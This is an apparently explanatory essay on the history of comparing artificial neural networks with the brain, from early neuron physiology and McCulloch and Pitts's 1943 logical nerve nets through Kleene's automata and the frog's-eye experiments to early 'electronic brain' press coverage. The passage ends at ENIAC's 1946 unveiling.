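# Neural networks as models of the brain: where the idea came from and how it has shaped expectations of AI

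## Nerve cells, artificial neurons and three kinds of comparison

An artificial neural network is a large web of small calculations in which the result of one serves as an input to others. Today's chatbots, image generators and translation systems are networks of this kind. The name and part of the original design come from the brain's nerve cells. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published an early mathematical theory of such networks, which they meant as a theory of the nervous system. Engineers later developed the mathematics in ways that drew little on biology. People still use the biological vocabulary, and they still reason from brains to machines in research papers, company announcements, newspapers, forecasts and court rulings. Whether such reasoning is sound often depends on what a nerve cell does and what an artificial neuron leaves out.

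### The neuron as physiologists knew it around 1940

In the late nineteenth century anatomists still disagreed about whether nervous tissue consists of separate cells. The Italian physician Camillo Golgi held that it forms one continuous mesh. His Spanish rival Santiago Ramón y Cajal used Golgi's own staining method to argue that the cells are separate, and the two men shared the Nobel Prize of 1906. In his prize lecture, *The structure and connexions of neurons* (1906), Ramón y Cajal reported that nerve cells, or neurons, meet "in contiguity but not in continuity", meaning that they touch without merging. He also described how signals travel along the cell's branching extensions, the dendrites, towards the cell body, and then away from it along a single long fibre, the axon. One axon can reach many other cells. In the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, he traced tiny "grain" cells whose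 fibres each brush past many much larger neurons.

The English physiologist Charles Sherrington coined the word "synapse" for the junction between two neurons, according to *Insights into the life and work of Sir Charles Sherrington* (2010). Some signals that cross a synapse excite the receiving cell, pushing it towards sending a signal of its own, and others inhibit it. In *Inhibition as a Coordinative Factor*, Sherrington (1932) described measuring excitation against inhibition in the leg reflexes of animals. A single electric shock to a nerve in the leg made a muscle twitch by a repeatable amount. A volley of inhibitory impulses sent before the shock made the twitch smaller. Two inhibitory volleys reduced it more than one did, and an excitatory volley sent in between undid part of the inhibition. Sherrington concluded that an "algebraic summation" of the opposed influences takes place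 at the individual neuron. Artificial networks retain this summation more directly than anything else physiologists had learned about the cell by then.

Sherrington shared his Nobel Prize with Edgar Adrian, who had worked out what a nerve fibre transmits. In *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres*, Adrian (1932) described how he and his colleague Yngve Zotterman cut down a frog's muscle until it contained a single sense organ, then stretched the muscle and recorded from the one fibre that led away from it. The pulses were all the same size, but their rate rose from about 10 a second to 50 or more as the stretch increased. A fibre therefore sends a full pulse or none, which physiologists call the "all-or-none" law. A stronger stimulus produces more frequent pulses, and more fibres carry them.

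*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) opens by summarizing how these parts work together. A neuron fires only when the excitation reaching it exceeds its threshold. No one had seen a single synapse make a neuron fire. Several neighbouring synapses had to deliver impulses within a quarter of a millisecond, and the cell then took more than half a millisecond to respond. For a short time after firing, no stimulus could make it fire again.

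McCulloch and Pitts had already simplified the anatomy in their summary by placing synapses only on the cell body, although Ramón y Cajal had described contacts on the dendrites too. They also considered whether an inhibitory synapse works by producing a chemical that raises the threshold, but set the idea aside until someone found evidence for it. Physiologists later did, and chemical signalling turned out to be the usual way neurons both inhibit and excite each other.

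### The artificial unit

An artificial neuron, or unit, keeps the adding and the threshold and drops nearly everything else. Its inputs are plain numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on. The unit multiplies each input by a number of its own, the weight, then adds up the products, adds one more number b (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Designers choose f, the activation function, from a few simple curves. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which appears in the University of Edinburgh's *Neural networks introduction*. It leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

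Suppose a unit has three inputs with the values 1, 0.5 and 1, the weights 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5, and a bias of −0.3. The total is

(0.8 × 1) + (0.6 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × 1) − 0.3 = 0.3

and since 0.3 is positive, the output is 0.3. Now double the third input, from 1 to 2. The total falls to −0.2 and the output to 0. The third input acts here as an inhibitory synapse would, because its weight is negative. The bias does the work of a threshold: the weighted inputs have to come to more than 0.3 before the unit puts out anything.

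An output of 0.3 most closely resembles a real neuron's firing rate, not one of its all-or-none pulses. Neuroscientists use the same shortcut in rate models, which describe each neuron by its firing rate and ignore the timing of individual pulses, as a lecturer explains in an MIT OpenCourseWare recording. Adrian's frog experiment supports this shortcut to some extent, because the firing rate in that fibre did carry the strength of the stretch, but it doesn't show that the rate carries everything that matters in the rest of the nervous system.

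### Layers and training

A single unit can do very little, so designers stack units in layers. The input layer holds the raw numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph. One or more hidden layers transform them, and the output layer gives the answer, perhaps scores for "cat" and "dog". In the basic design, numbers pass in one direction only. Poole and Mackworth (2023) call this a feed-forward network in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 8.1*.

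The activation function makes it worthwhile to stack layers. If each layer only multiplied and added, two layers could do no more than one, just as doubling a number and then tripling the result is the same as multiplying it by six. Replacing negative totals with zero, as ReLU does, removes this limit, and a network with enough units can then fit very complicated patterns.

Layers have some precedent in anatomy. Ramón y Cajal described the retina as three rows of neurons, each connecting to the next, a description that would nearly fit a modern network diagram. But he also found fibres running the other way, from the brain into the retina of birds, which have no equivalent in a feed-forward network, and he admitted that he couldn't say what they were for.

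The weights of a large network start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. Suppose the unit in the example should have given 0.5 for its original inputs. It gave 0.3, so it fell short by 0.2. A simple learning rule changes each weight by a small fraction of the error, say a tenth, times that weight's input. The weights go from 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5 to 0.82, 0.61 and −0.48, and the bias, on the same principle, goes from −0.3 to −0.28. With the same inputs, the unit now gives 0.365, which is closer to 0.5. Training repeats this kind of correction over a huge number of examples, in steps small enough that a fix for one example doesn't ruin the answers to the rest.

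Units in hidden layers are difficult to train because the examples specify the network's final output but not what those units should produce. The standard solution is backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight should change. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the system.

### What the unit leaves out

| | Biological neurons | Artificial units |
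|---|---|---|
| Signals | Pulses of constant size; strength shows in their rate and in the number of active fibres | One number per unit, which can take any value the activation function allows |
| Timing | Pulses last a few thousandths of a second, and their exact timing can matter | No time inside the basic unit; layers simply follow one another |
| Chemistry | Transmitters carry signals across most synapses; substances such as dopamine change how cells respond | None |
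| Cell types | Dozens to thousands, depending on how finely one sorts | Usually a handful of formulas, repeated many times |
| Energy use | About 20 watts for a whole human brain | About a kilowatt for one high-end data-centre chip; large systems need thousands of chips |
| Learning | Synapses grow stronger or weaker throughout life; no complete account exists of what guides the changes | A program measures the error and adjusts the weights, mostly before the system goes into use |

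The row on cell types needs the most care because the numbers depend heavily on the method. Biologists now sort brain cells by recording which genes each cell is using and grouping similar cells with software. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* (2025) compares two atlases of the whole mouse brain, each covering more than four million cells. One divides them into 5,322 groups and the other into 5,030. The ten largest groups hold over a quarter of the cells in one atlas and over half in the other, so most of the variety is in small groups. *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)* reports that the biologist Sten Linnarsson presented an atlas of the adult human brain with more than 3.3 million cells in 31 main categories. Those categories have finer divisions below them, so the lower number doesn't mean that human brains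 are less varied than mouse brains. All of these atlases also include groups of cells that are not neurons. According to *From the brain cell atlas to precision neurology* (2026), definitions of cell types also vary with the brain region, the equipment and the software settings. Still, by any of these counts, the brain has far more kinds of parts than a typical artificial network.

The brain's individual parts are also more complicated than their artificial counterparts. Stanford's course notes, *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe the artificial neuron as a very coarse model of a real one. Real dendrites carry out complex calculations before anything reaches the cell body, and a synapse is a changing system that no single weight can describe. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) adds that pyramidal cells, an important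 kind of neuron in the cortex, have separate sets of dendrites for signals coming in from the senses and signals coming back from other brain areas. Training can also change an artificial weight from positive to negative, which turns excitation into inhibition, but Sherrington found no good evidence of a nerve fibre switching from exciting a target cell to inhibiting that same cell.

The differences between real and artificial neurons don't matter for a system that only has to sort photographs. For someone trying to explain a brain, their importance depends on the question, and neuroscientists simplify too. Lecture slides from Harvard (2023) arrange models of the neuron on a scale from the weighted sum to detailed reconstructions of a cell's branches and the channels in its membrane. The more realistic models are harder to analyse and slower to run. Farisco and colleagues, who think current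 networks miss a good deal that is important, accept that some higher-level properties of a brain may not depend on every detail below. But Poole and Mackworth (2023) point out in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* that simple models of neurons can't account for the behaviour of even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't rule out the artificial unit as a model of real neurons, but anyone who proposes it as one has to show that it captures what matters for the behaviour in question.

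### Three claims that sound alike

"Neural networks are like the brain" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them easily, sometimes within one paragraph.

Comparing neural networks to the brain can mean that the brain was a source of ideas for them. Poole and Mackworth, for example, note that the brain runs a huge number of processes at once with no master controller. This suggests a way of computing quite unlike that of a conventional computer, which has a few processors and a large, passive memory. The evidence for such a claim is in what the designers read and wrote. They need not have understood the brain correctly, since a mistaken theory of the brain can still lead someone to a useful machine.

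It can also mean that the network is a brain model, meant to explain how a real nervous system works. Neuroscientists have, for instance, simulated the swimming of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, using the known anatomy and physiology of its nerve cells. If the fish's neurons turned out to work differently, the explanation would fail, even if the simulated lamprey swam well. Most networks in commercial use were never proposed as brain models. Computer science students at the University of British Columbia (UBC) learn from their lecture slides that neural nets are loosely inspired by biology but "certainly are not a model of how the brain works". Researchers have been trying since 2014 to measure whether some trained networks resemble brains anyway.

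The comparison can also mean that the brain gives a reason to expect something of machines. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this way when he accepted an honorary doctorate in Toronto in June 2025. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's article *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he said that the brain is a biological computer and asked why a "digital brain" shouldn't do the same things. The argument is appealing because, as the computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen of the University of Helsinki puts it, the human brain is the only "device" that everyone agrees is intelligent.

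Sutskever's argument relies on little biology. If the brain is a physical system and its abilities come from computation, then some machine could in principle have those abilities, even if it worked in a completely different way. Because it assumes so little, the argument doesn't show when such a machine could be built or by what method. Farisco and colleagues also start from the brain as a physical and chemical system, and they accept that emulating its functions is possible in theory. They compare this with "life in the test tube", since biologists know all the molecular components of the simplest organisms but no one has yet assembled a living one from the separated parts. The claims that such a machine will arrive soon, or that making today's networks bigger will produce it, need further premises with their own evidence.

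Poole and Mackworth describe one such premise, the hypothesis that the best way to reproduce what a brain does is to copy how it does it, and they suggest testing it by trying to build intelligence both with and without the brain's mechanism. Success without the mechanism would strongly support the expectation of capable machines, but neuroscientists would learn almost nothing about neurons from it. Similarly, a network would be a better brain model if its internal activity matched recordings from an animal's visual system, but the match wouldn't show that larger versions will reason like people. McCulloch and Pitts had nerve cells in mind in 1943, but that isn't evidence that today's networks work like brains or will come to match them.

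## McCulloch and Pitts: neurons as logic, 1943

A group in Chicago that included Pitts had spent several years writing equations for networks of nerve fibres before McCulloch and Pitts published their 1943 paper. Writers on neural networks often date the subject from that paper. According to Piccinini's *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (2004), the paper was new in describing nerve activity with logic and the mathematical idea of computation, and in offering the result as an explanation of the mind.

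### Nerve networks before logic

Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist from Ukraine, founded the Chicago group. He came to biology while studying how tiny droplets split in two at the Westinghouse laboratories in Pittsburgh, because they reminded him of dividing cells. Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, retells a story from his early days at the University of Chicago. The physiologist Anton Carlson walked into his office, saw a desk, a chair and Rashevsky with a pencil, and asked where his apparatus was. Rashevsky replied that he was a mathematical biologist.

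Rashevsky's theory of nerve excitation had two quantities in it, one exciting (e) and one inhibiting (i). In its simplest form a stimulus of strength S changes them at these rates:

de/dt = K·S − k(e − e₀)

di/dt = M·S − m(i − i₀)

Here e₀ and i₀ are the resting levels, and K, k, M and m are constants to fit to experiments. Both quantities rise with the stimulus and fall back towards their resting levels afterwards, and the fibre becomes excited when e exceeds i. In a network, the balance of e and i determined how often the next fibre sent impulses. Rashevsky knew that real nerves were more complicated, but he argued that physicists get practical results by studying ideal fluids and dimensionless points, neither of which exists.

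His students extended the theory. Alston Householder asked what level of activity a network settles into under constant stimulation, and Herbert Landahl studied how people tell one intensity from another. Pitts, who attended classes at Chicago without enrolling, wanted to know how a network reaches a steady state and whether it stays there. To keep the mathematics manageable, he assumed that a signal takes the same time to pass through every fibre, and he used that time as his unit. He also posed what he called the inverse network problem, which was to construct a network that produces a given pattern of activity. The uniform time step and the inverse problem both reappeared in his 1943 paper with McCulloch.

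(Pitts and his friend Jerome Lettvin, a medical student, also published a mathematical theory of psychosis in the group's journal, with equations linking intensity of emotion to intensity of activity. It was a prank. By Lettvin's account nobody noticed.)

### McCulloch's psychons

McCulloch was a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, about 25 years older than Pitts, who kept returning to the philosophical question of how a brain can know anything. In the 1920s, as he later told it, he tried to invent "a kind of least psychic event", the psychon. A psychon either happened or didn't, and it happened only if its cause had happened, so its occurrence implied something about the past. It passed that information on to later psychons, and psychons could combine into the equivalent of more complicated statements. Around 1929 it struck him that the all-or-none pulse of a neuron fitted this description.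 The evidence for this early history is thin, since Piccinini could trace it only to McCulloch's own later essays.

At Yale, from 1934, McCulloch did experiments with the Dutch physiologist Johannes Dusser de Barenne. They put strychnine on small patches of a monkey's cortex and recorded where large electrical spikes appeared. Strychnine on one area could produce spikes in a second area even when strychnine on the second produced none in the first, so the connections had a direction. Meanwhile, McCulloch's work on the logic of psychons had stalled on closed loops of neurons. If activity travels round a loop and returns to where it started, an event seems to be one of its own causes, and he didn't have the mathematics to deal with that.

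McCulloch moved to Chicago in 1941 and met Pitts there. Abraham writes that Lettvin introduced them early in 1942, but McCulloch remembered meeting Pitts at Rashevsky's seminar in 1941. Pitts, still a teenager, moved in with McCulloch's family. By McCulloch's account, Pitts did all the hard technical work, some of it with methods McCulloch didn't understand.

Together they dropped the differential equations. Rashevsky's group had described how often a fibre sends impulses, but McCulloch and Pitts described each impulse separately, as something that either happens or doesn't at a given moment. This let them use propositional logic, in which statements are either true or false and are combined with AND, OR and NOT. They also drew on the work of the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 had defined computation using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape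 according to fixed rules. They cited only three works, all books of logic. Lettvin believed that Pitts already thought of the brain as a logical machine before he met McCulloch, but Piccinini found no trace of the idea in Pitts's earlier papers and thinks that McCulloch contributed it.

### Five assumptions

McCulloch and Pitts set down five assumptions about their neurons:

1. A neuron either fires or doesn't.
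2. It fires when a certain fixed number of its synapses receive impulses at nearly the same time. Neither the neuron's earlier activity nor the position of the synapses makes a difference to this number.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. One active inhibitory synapse is enough to stop the neuron from firing at that moment.
5. The structure of the network never changes.

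They knew that some of these assumptions were false. Their introduction describes how a neuron becomes harder or easier to excite after it has fired, which contradicts the fixed number. It also describes learning as a lasting change in the network, which contradicts the fixed structure. They were less sure about inhibition. They wrote that experiments hadn't yet shown whether it was an absolute veto or only a rise in the threshold, though Piccinini says they admitted that the veto was false. The all-or-none law was standard physiology. The assumption about delay is important because it lets all the neurons in a network operate in step, with each moment's firing depending only on the moment before.

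McCulloch and Pitts argued that for any network that breaks one of their assumptions, someone can design another that obeys all five and behaves in the same way, perhaps with some delay. If real inhibition only raises the threshold, for instance, a few extra neurons can reproduce the effect using vetoes. So the false assumptions did not undermine the logic, whatever physiologists went on to discover about these details. The argument works for questions about what a network can do, but it doesn't explain how a particular piece of nervous tissue does it. McCulloch and Pitts acknowledged this, writing that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation."

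### Nets for AND, OR and NOT

Take two neurons A and B, each of which sends one ending to a third neuron, C. The mathematician Stephen Kleene drew such nets with the threshold written on each cell, in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene, 1951). In his version:

| Net | Endings on C | Threshold of C | C fires at time t if |
|---|---|---|---|
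| AND | A and B both excite | 2 | A and B both fired at t − 1 |
| OR | A and B both excite | 1 | at least one of them fired at t − 1 |
| AND NOT | A excites, B inhibits | 1 | A fired at t − 1 and B didn't |

Every neuron in the 1943 drawings has a threshold of two. Where one signal has to be enough to fire a neuron, the incoming axon has two endings on it, which has the same effect as one ending and a threshold of one.

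These cells closely resemble the modern unit. Excitatory endings act as weights of +1, the total must reach a threshold for the cell to fire, and the output is 1 or 0. But a single inhibitory impulse stops the cell from firing, however many excitatory impulses arrive, whereas in Sherrington's reflexes and in a modern unit, inhibition subtracts from excitation and enough excitation can outweigh it.

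No net can compute NOT alone. A cell that fired whenever B was silent would have to fire even when it received no input, which the model doesn't allow. McCulloch and Pitts turned this into a theorem. A network without loops can realize a logical formula, after some delay, exactly when the formula is false whenever all its parts are false. "A and not B" meets this condition, but "not B" doesn't, because it is true when B is false. Kleene got around the restriction by treating a cell's silence as the signal, so that a cell that fires when B fires represents "not B" when it is silent.

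The three nets can be combined to build many others. Suppose a network has two input neurons and its response can depend on whether each one fired at each of the last three moments. Those six yes-or-no facts allow 2⁶ = 64 possible histories. For every history that should trigger a response, Kleene adds one cell that fires for that history alone, using short chains of relay cells to delay the older signals. All these cells feed a final OR cell, which fires two steps after any of the chosen histories is complete. The network can't respond to the history in which nothing fired, but it can be built to respond to any selection of the other 63, which allows 2⁶³ different responses, about nine billion billion. This construction completely solves Pitts's inverse problem for networks without loops.

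### Cold that feels hot

The example McCulloch and Pitts chose was an illusion. Touch the skin with something cold for an instant and the person feels heat. Hold it there longer and the person feels only cold. The net has a heat receptor and a cold receptor, a "heat cell" and a "cold cell" whose firing goes with each sensation, and two cells in between:

- The relay fires one step after the cold receptor.
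- The cold cell fires if the relay and the cold receptor both fired a step ago, so it needs cold on two steps running.
- The "gone" cell fires if the relay fired a step ago and the cold receptor didn't. It marks cold that has just stopped.
- The heat cell fires if either the heat receptor or the "gone" cell fired a step ago.

In Kleene's notation, the cold cell has a threshold of two, the other cells have a threshold of one, and the cold receptor has an inhibitory ending on the "gone" cell. The table shows a touch that lasts one step and another that lasts three.

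| Step | Brief touch: cells that fire | Longer touch: cells that fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cold receptor | cold receptor |
| 2 | relay | cold receptor, relay |
| 3 | "gone" cell | cold receptor, relay, cold cell |
| 4 | heat cell | relay, cold cell |
| 5 | none | "gone" cell |
| 6 | none | heat cell |

The net correctly produces heat and no cold for the brief touch, and cold with no heat before it for the longer touch. But after the longer touch, the heat cell fires at step 6, when the cold object has gone, although the description of the illusion says this touch should feel only cold. The printed formula has the same consequence. Another cell or two would easily fix this, and McCulloch and Pitts never claimed to have found the real circuit. They pointed out that different assumptions about the receptors would lead to different nets for the same illusion. They also chose a duration of two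 synaptic delays purely for simplicity. Each delay is a little over half a millisecond, so the two together are far shorter than any touch.

McCulloch and Pitts concluded from the example that a sensation depends on the wiring between skin and brain as well as on the world. The net illustrates this even if the actual circuit is different.

### Loops

In a network without loops, every signal eventually runs out at the far end, so the last cell's firing depends only on what the inputs did over a fixed number of recent steps. Loops remove that limit. Kleene gave an example with a single cell that has a threshold of one, an excitatory ending from an input N and another from its own axon. If N fires once, the cell fires and then keeps exciting itself forever, so its activity shows that N has fired at some time, but not when. If the threshold is raised to two and the cell starts in the active state,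 it keeps firing only as long as N fires at every step, so its activity shows that N has fired at every step since the start.

This continued firing is memory, and it is why McCulloch cared so much about loops. It also makes the mathematics harder, because a formula for such a cell has to use phrases like "there was some moment at which" or "at every moment so far" instead of listing a few recent moments. The starting state matters too, since a self-exciting cell that is firing now might have been set off by N or might have been firing from the beginning.

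McCulloch and Pitts used loops to reproduce the effects of learning in a network that never changes. Suppose that neuron A can't at first make neuron C fire, but can once it has fired together with B, which already excites C. A fixed network can behave identically if it has a loop that starts when A and B fire together, never stops, and lets A's impulses get through to C from then on. But McCulloch and Pitts didn't believe that animals learn like this. They wrote that learning survives sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma, and they regarded it as a real and enduring change in the nervous system. Networks that learn by changing their connections came later.

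McCulloch and Pitts's general treatment of loops is nearly unreadable. They admitted it was sketchy and blamed lack of space. Piccinini reports that it contains errors and that commentators have complained about it since the first review. Kleene called this part of the paper obscure and worked out the subject from scratch.

### What the nets can compute

Piccinini identifies two errors in the common claim that McCulloch and Pitts proved their networks could compute anything a Turing machine can.

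McCulloch and Pitts didn't prove their claim about computation. They discussed computation only in one short passage near the end of the technical part, which begins "It is easily shown." They also didn't say exactly what it would mean for a network to compute a number.

McCulloch and Pitts claimed that a network could match a Turing machine if it had a tape, scanners to read the tape, and some means of moving and marking it. Without these, they wrote, a network with loops can compute some of the numbers that a Turing machine can, but "not all of them".

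A network with a fixed number of neurons can store only a limited amount of information. Ten neurons, each firing or silent, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Suppose the network receives a run of pulses on one input, then a run on another, and must fire only if the two runs are equally long. Among first runs of 1 to 1,025 pulses, at least two must leave the network in the same state, so it will respond to any second run in the same way after either of them and get some cases wrong. Adding neurons raises the limit but doesn't remove it, whereas a Turing machine can record a run of any length as tally marks on its tape.

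McCulloch himself helped to spread the mistake. In a 1948 letter quoted by Piccinini, he told a colleague the paper had shown that such nets could compute any computable number. In a discussion around the same time, he said that he and Pitts had thought they were "treating the brain as a Turing machine".

### From firing to meaning

The paper's title contains the word "ideas", and McCulloch and Pitts claimed to account for them in the last section. Their argument was roughly that a neuron either fires or doesn't, as a statement is either true or false. Whether it fires depends on earlier firings according to a formula of logic, so for each firing there is a statement that describes what must have caused it. This much is just a useful notation, but McCulloch and Pitts also said that the activity of a neuron is "inherently propositional", that a psychon, or unit of mental activity, is the activity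 of a single neuron, and that mental events therefore have meaning, in the sense that they are about something. They concluded that the mind no longer "goes more ghostly than a ghost", a phrase from a 1940 book in which Sherrington had failed to find a place for the mind in the physical world.

Piccinini expects most readers to reject as fallacious the step from "a statement describes this firing" to "this firing makes a statement", and it's hard to disagree. A lamp wired in series with two switches lights only when both are closed, so the formula "A and B" describes the circuit just as it describes the AND cell. The engineer Claude Shannon had shown in 1938 how to describe electrical switching circuits in this logic, and nobody concluded that the circuits had thoughts. If neurons differ from switches in this respect, the difference must come from something other than the logical form, which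 is the same for both.

A cell that fires only after certain causes does carry information about them, and meaning may be built out of information of this kind. But the heat illusion shows how much would still be missing. The heat cell fires after warmth and also after a brief cold. If its firing means whatever can cause it, then it means "warm, or briefly cold", which is true in both cases, so there is no illusion. For there to be an illusion, the firing has to mean just "warm", and nothing in the wiring singles out that cause. The cell's job in the animal may be to register warmth, but then the meaning comes from that job rather than from the logic. McCulloch never stated this problem explicitly, and according to Piccinini, people working on computational theories of mind didn't begin discussing it until the late 1960s.

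### Who took it up

Hardly any biologists took up the theory. Lettvin recalled that "the whole field of neurology and neurobiology ignored" it, and that the people it inspired went on to found artificial intelligence. Lettvin isn't always a reliable witness (he also said that McCulloch and Pitts hadn't known of Turing's work, which their paper mentions by name), but Piccinini agrees with him here, and says the reason was that the theory made no predictions a physiologist could test. Even McCulloch and Pitts made no direct use of it in their later laboratory work. Many mathematically minded neuroscientists went back to differential equations, although Rashevsky himself eventually judged logic the better tool for interacting neurons.

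Mathematicians and engineers were keener, and John von Neumann used the paper's notation to describe the design of a digital computer. Piccinini cites the philosopher Margaret Boden for the view that both later schools of artificial intelligence descend from the paper: connectionism, which builds intelligence from networks of simple units, and symbolic AI, which builds it from explicit symbols and rules.

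Kleene made the theory rigorous at RAND in the summer of 1951. He asked which patterns of past input a network can pick out by making a certain cell fire. His answer was a class he named regular events, which can be described by starting with single moments of input and using only choice, succession and repetition. "An even number of pulses so far" is regular, but "as many pulses from A as from B" is not, for the reason given above. He also defined a more general device, the finite automaton, whose parts can each take any of a fixed number of states, and showed that it can do no more than the nerve nets. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, list the nerve nets among the first definitions of such machines. They concede that finite automata can do less than Turing machines, but doubt that the extra power matters much in practice. Finite automata became a basic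 part of computer science, and programmers still search text with "regular expressions", though none of this depends on whether the nets resemble real nerves.

Kleene thought it implausible that McCulloch and Pitts's model, or any of its variants, fitted the nervous system exactly, or that an animal would trust important information to a single neuron. Some bodily control doesn't look digital. Breathing, for example, mostly follows the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which varies continuously. Kleene claimed only that "it could be this way", and that the real process was quite possibly similar to the model in some significant respect.

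Turing and other logicians had argued that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person can do by following fixed rules. McCulloch and Pitts suggested that the limits of their nets gave this claim a psychological justification, and Piccinini argues that after 1943 many people came to treat it as an established fact about brains. He finds this ironic. McCulloch and Pitts had simplified the neuron so that they could describe the brain with logic and Turing machines, and later writers cited the result as evidence that the brain is a computer, which their paper had assumed. Anyone who predicts what computers will do from the claim that the brain is a computer needs better support for that claim than the 1943 paper.

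### What the frog's eye reports

By the late 1950s McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin were all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where they and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana began recording from the optic nerve of frogs. Earlier physiologists had used small spots of light and found fibres that responded when the light went on, when it went off, or both. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, suspected that spots of light were the wrong thing to show a frog, because a frog will starve among food that doesn't move but will jump at almost any small moving object.

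So they gave it more to look at. They opened a small flap of bone to reach the nerve or the part of the brain where it ends, and placed the frog's eye at the centre of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. Magnets outside the hemisphere moved discs, squares and strips around on the inner surface while an electrode picked up the impulses of single fibres. They found four main kinds:

| Fibres | What makes them fire | Approximate width of the area each one covers |
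|---|---|---|
| Contrast detectors | A sharp edge, moving or still | 2° |
| Convexity detectors | A small dark object with a curved or pointed outline, moving into view | up to about 7° |
| Moving-edge detectors | Any distinct edge, but only while it moves | 12° |
| Dimming detectors | A drop in the light | 15° |

The surprising fibres were the convexity detectors, which responded to the corner of a square but not to a straight dark edge passing through the area. If a small object entered the area and stopped, the fibre kept firing until a tenth of a second of darkness permanently ended the response. When Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, the fibre stayed silent. It fired vigorously when they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, but was silent when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two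 together. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". Making the light 300 times dimmer hardly changed the results.

The four kinds of fibre end in four separate layers of the frog's brain. Each layer forms a map of the whole retina, and the maps line up. When the experimenters cut an optic nerve and waited about three months, the fibres grew back to roughly the right places on the maps, and to the correct layers without any mixing.

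The frog experiment could not have refuted the logical calculus of 1943. Someone could design a McCulloch–Pitts net that fires for small dark moving objects and stays quiet for photographs of grass, since such nets can produce almost any response that needs only a limited memory. Lettvin and colleagues never mention the calculus. They instead discuss a scheme that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1947, in which the brain recognizes a shape by running through transformations of it, such as enlargements. They judged this unlikely in the frog, but noted that McCulloch and Pitts had meant the scheme for a kind of recognition that frogs don't have.

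In the frog, the eye does much of the interpretation before signals reach the brain. This is evidence against an idea that fits naturally with the calculus, that the senses deliver simple facts, one for each point of light, and the brain reasons from them. The responses also came in degrees. A convexity detector fired more for more sharply curved objects, and a moving-edge detector fired faster for faster edges. Lettvin and colleagues suggested that the retina might do this with cells that add up voltages, which is closer to Rashevsky's continuous quantities than to true and false. They also found fibres running from the brain back to the retina, like those Ramón y Cajal had seen in birds, and thought these altered the sensitivity of the cells they were recording from.

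They had learned all this by showing a frog the kinds of things it eats and flees from, and they could not have used any calculus to work out which things to try. But in a footnote they thanked Oliver Selfridge, whose experiments with mechanical pattern recognizers had helped prompt the work.

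## The "electronic brain" in the press, 1945 to 1963

Most newspaper readers came across the brain comparison in the late 1940s, in reports on digital computers. These machines carried out instructions that a person had written, one after another, unlike neural networks, whose behavior depends on their weights. But the design that most later computers followed borrowed some of its language from McCulloch and Pitts, and journalists, officials and some scientists took the comparison much further than the designer had.

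### Neurons in a design for a computer

In early 1945 John von Neumann wrote the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, a plan for a computer that would keep its instructions in a fast internal store. According to *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, he called the machine's parts "organs", its store "memory" and the building blocks that engineers now call gates "neurons". He also likened the input and output devices to sensory and motor nerves. McCulloch and Pitts had described nerve cells as if they were elements of logic, and von Neumann reversed the comparison. A mistake about real neurons would have mattered much less to his work than to theirs, because a circuit of vacuum tubes can compute AND whether or not any real neuron does.

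While writing the report, von Neumann was talking with a group that wanted to found a "Teleological Society" to explore the idea that organisms and machines are essentially equivalent. The society was never founded, but its proponents relaunched the project as cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines steer themselves towards goals. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the word famous with a best-selling book in 1948. At conferences that the Macy Foundation sponsored from 1946 to 1953, participants repeatedly discussed how brains relate to computers and whether machines could learn from their surroundings.

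Von Neumann avoided calling computers brains. In lectures he was preparing while dying of cancer, he argued that neurons combine digital signals, which are all-or-none, with analog quantities, which vary continuously, and so aren't equivalent to switches. "Memory" is the one biological term of his that everyone still uses, though hardly anyone now hears it as a comparison with the brain.

Some cyberneticists built machines that had little in common with computers. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016), which covers BBC broadcasts on brains and machines, describes the battery-powered "tortoises" that the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built in Bristol in 1948 and 1949. A tortoise wandered in loops until its photocell detected a light, then steered straight for it and turned away when it got close. If it hit something, a switch made it move backwards and forwards until it was free.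 These simple parts produced behaviour that looked purposeful and often surprised people. But Walter had promised much more on the radio a few weeks before he started building. He said his mechanical pet would moan in cold weather, come out from under the sofa at a low whistle and give intruders electric shocks. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson replied in a talk of his own that a real tortoise would find such a machine "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate."

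### ENIAC meets the reporters

ENIAC, at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School, weighed 30 tons and contained more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. The US Army had paid for it to calculate firing tables for its guns, but the engineers finished it three months after Japan surrendered, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. According to *ENIAC* (Martin, 1995), the unveiling on 14 February 1946 was so theatrical because several well-known scientists had regarded the machine as a waste of government money, and the Moore School wanted public support for its successor, the EDVAC.

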